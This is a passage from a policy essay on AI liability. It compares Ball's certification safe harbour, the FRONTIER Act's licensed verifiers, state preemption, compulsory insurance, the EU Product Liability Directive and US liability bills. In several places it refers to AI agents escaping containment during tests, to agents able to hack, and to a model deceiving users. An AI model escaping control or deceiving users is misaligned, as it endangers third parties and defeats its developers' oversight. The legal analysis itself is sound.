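| Federal duties with licensed auditors | A federal official, by regulation | Auditors and verifiers that the developer hires | Mostly unchanged |
| Compulsory insurance | Government sets the amount of cover, insurers set conditions | Insurers | Unchanged, but more money to pay victims |
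| Regulation that leaves liability standing | Regulators, then courts | Regulators before harm, courts after it | Easier to prove if the company broke a rule |

### Private certification with a safe harbour

A safe harbour is protection from some liability in exchange for meeting set conditions. Ball (2025) proposes one for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private organisations, and each would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these organisations, which would then audit it every year. As long as the developer stayed certified, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

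The developer would remain liable for what its models do while under its control, such as escaping during a test, and for breaking civil rights or consumer protection statutes. It would also lose the safe harbour if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in, but the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have had to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

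Ball compares AI models to electricity and telephones. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make a developer pay for everything people do with AI. He also worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China. The comparison is weaker when a developer can see what a customer is doing, as OpenAI could when its systems flagged the alleged shooter's account. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America.

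Certifiers that compete for customers may do so by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. To address this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose its safe harbour. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that also approved careless developers.

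Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $50 million a year more than a lenient one, and losing the safe harbour would add $1 billion to the developer's expected liability. If the lenient certifier has a 2 percent chance of losing its licence each year, choosing it adds $20 million to the expected liability, so the developer still saves $30 million. The threat of revocation would deter the developer from choosing the lenient certifier only if the chance were above 5 percent. The commission would probably discover most leniency after something had gone badly wrong, and it might hesitate to revoke a licence on which half the industry depended. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument.

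He also suggests weaker versions. Certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Or the safe harbour could cover only incidents with less than, say, $500 million of property damage. A certified developer would then remain liable for the largest harms, which it may be unable to pay for, but not for smaller ones that it can pay for.

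California considered a similar plan in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. In the 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", whose certification would strengthen a developer's defence in suits over personal injury or property damage. These organizations would certify particular models and applications, while Ball proposes certifying the whole company because developers change their models so often. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California did pass that year, contains no safe harbour.

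### Federal duties with licensed auditors

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
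|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

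A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois but is harder, because the verifier must decide whether the company's safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets such a limit.

This test is looser than Hand's inequality. Suppose a model would produce $50 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $10 million precaution would halve that harm. The model passes the test without the precaution, but a court applying Hand's inequality would find the omission negligent.

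The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether they were enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods.

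The bill would also close some gaps in the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. After ten days, a company that skipped the $10 million round of tests in the earlier example could owe more than it had saved, if a court treated the omission as a continuing violation.

This design also gives verifiers a reason to be lenient, because developers choose their own verifier. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, hopes that a free market of verifiers will attract former engineers from the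 AI companies. Some of these engineers may still own shares in those companies.

The July text penalises a developer that denies access or fails to respond to the verifier's advice, but does not clearly penalise one that responds and declines to make the recommended fix. The Under Secretary could make some fixes compulsory by regulation. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold would stay outside the law. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would not count as "large".

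The bill gives developers no safe harbour, but it does protect verifiers. A victim could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to become a verifier, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would then risk little more than losing its licence.

Developers might still argue that the FRONTIER Act blocks some tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred patients' negligence and strict liability claims. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing any law "or other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. This clause might bar a claim that a developer should have commissioned a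 more thorough audit. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should save most negligence claims, but Congress could avoid the dispute by mentioning tort law explicitly.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has been the most contested part of every recent federal proposal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

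Obernolte and Trahan then released a draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Representative Erin Houchin supported it, arguing that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China. The trade union federation AFL-CIO opposed it, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group whose president called the states a "backstop" while Congress stalled (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* covers both sides). Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy, who called preempting state laws a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far,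 but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

The FRONTIER Act adopted the draft's safety rules but narrowed the preemption of state law to rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of that preemption.

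On November 19 Trahan published an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Under either version, the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15 days. The November version would still let a state require a report within 24 hours, which the July version would not. It would therefore give companies a common minimum rather than the single rulebook they have asked for. Courts might also have to decide which law is stricter when a state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

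The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But he has not endorsed Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of the new version was still unpublished on November 29. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill, which expires then. Trump could veto a new bill. On December 4, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that lawmakers had still not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

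### Compulsory insurance

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would give insurers much of the work that the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers. A regulator would sort models into classes by their tested capabilities and set minimum cover for each class. For example, a model that helps experts find software flaws might need $1 billion of cover, and one that can break into well-defended networks by itself might need $20 billion. The developer would remain liable, and Weil would make that liability strict.

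If the more dangerous model had a 0.2 percent chance each year of exhausting its $20 billion policy, the premium would be at least $40 million a year. A safeguard that halved that chance would save the developer about $20 million a year, starting with the next premium, whereas a lawsuit might take years to create the same incentive.

American law already does something similar for rocket launches. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the "maximum probable loss" from each licensed launch, and the operator must insure against claims by the public up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower. For harm to the public, the estimate includes losses with a probability as low as one in ten million. Engineers can estimate this loss because they know how much fuel a rocket carries and where the debris could fall. Nobody can yet estimate it for an AI model, so a regulator would have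 to choose the $1 billion and the $20 billion largely by judgment.

Developers would have an incentive to keep a model's measured abilities just below the next class, perhaps by testing it less thoroughly, so the regulator would need independent tests. Premiums would reflect only the claims an insurer expects to pay, so an increase in untraceable thefts would not raise a model's premium.

Nobody sells $20 billion of cover for AI risks, so requiring it now would in effect ban the more dangerous model until insurers chose to offer that much. This might be right for some models, but legislators should recognise that they would be creating a licensing regime. If the minimum were lowered to what insurers already offer, insurers would have too little at stake.

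### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The last design keeps regulation and liability side by side, as American negligence law already does. A victim can use the defendant's breach of a safety rule to help prove her case, but a defendant who followed the rules can still be held liable. The EU is now extending a similar approach to AI through its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

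The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or provides it online. This settles a question in Europe that American courts are still considering in the ChatGPT cases. Liability does not depend on fault, but the victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

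Suppose a medical chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose and she is badly hurt. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the chatbot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
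- it malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use

If the chatbot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. Even without these facts, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that what she must prove is likely. The company can rebut every presumption. Following the AI Act would help its case, but would be a complete defence only if the law had required the feature that made the product defective.

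It is uncertain how far a breach of the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 of the AI Act would trigger the presumption. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems look like mandatory safety requirements, but Article 55 is more general, and a developer could argue that a duty to assess risks across the Union is not meant to protect a particular user. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself trigger the presumption.

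The directive does more for ordinary injuries than for systemic risk. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A hacked company such as Hugging Face could not claim. The directive does not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer whose model deceived its users in an entirely new way would probably rely on this defence.

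When several companies contribute to a product, the victim can sue the maker of the finished product and often also the maker of a defective component. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the division of responsibility between model makers, cloud providers and businesses. Being able to sue more than one company should help with this, although courts will have to decide when a general-purpose model counts as a component.

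### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The rules would have covered some victims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including businesses and people who suffered discrimination.

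In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. Supporters, including Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, thought that without it companies would face different liability rules in every EU country.

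After the withdrawal, a hacked European business has to rely on national law. Under German law, for example, a company that culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others is liable for the resulting damage. But German courts would first have to decide whether Article 55 is such a statute. So although the EU has common rules for preventing systemic risk, the rules for claiming compensation differ across its 27 member states.

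### American bills to widen or limit liability

In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue over defective design or failure to warn. The law would cover any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before deploying systems there. States could go further, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

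Sen. Josh Hawley argues that parents should be able to sue an AI company just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the Hawley-Durbin bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill is less radical than its critics suggest, since liability under the provision that Reason quotes still depends on a failure to take reasonable care.

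The agent escapes led to narrower bills. In October 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This would remove the main difficulty in LASST's suit, which depends on what OpenAI "knowingly" did. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability at the time, so under the bill such a case would depend on whether its containment was reasonable.

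Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Many victims of a large cyberattack would be third parties who had never used the model. A broader draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also preempt some state AI rules while allowing stronger ones (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

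At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm asked Congress to go further than the Hawley-Murphy bill and adopt strict liability for developers. He pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That worry is a stronger objection to strict liability than to the bill, which a company could satisfy by taking reasonable precautions.

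Other legislators want to limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from many civil suits if they published certain information about their models. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this kind of exchange a "carrot". Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for how they used AI with their patients and clients. Supporters hope that these professionals would choose AI tools more carefully if they knew how the tools worked. But a hospital that understands a frontier model still can't fix its faults, and immunity would give the developer less reason to fix them.
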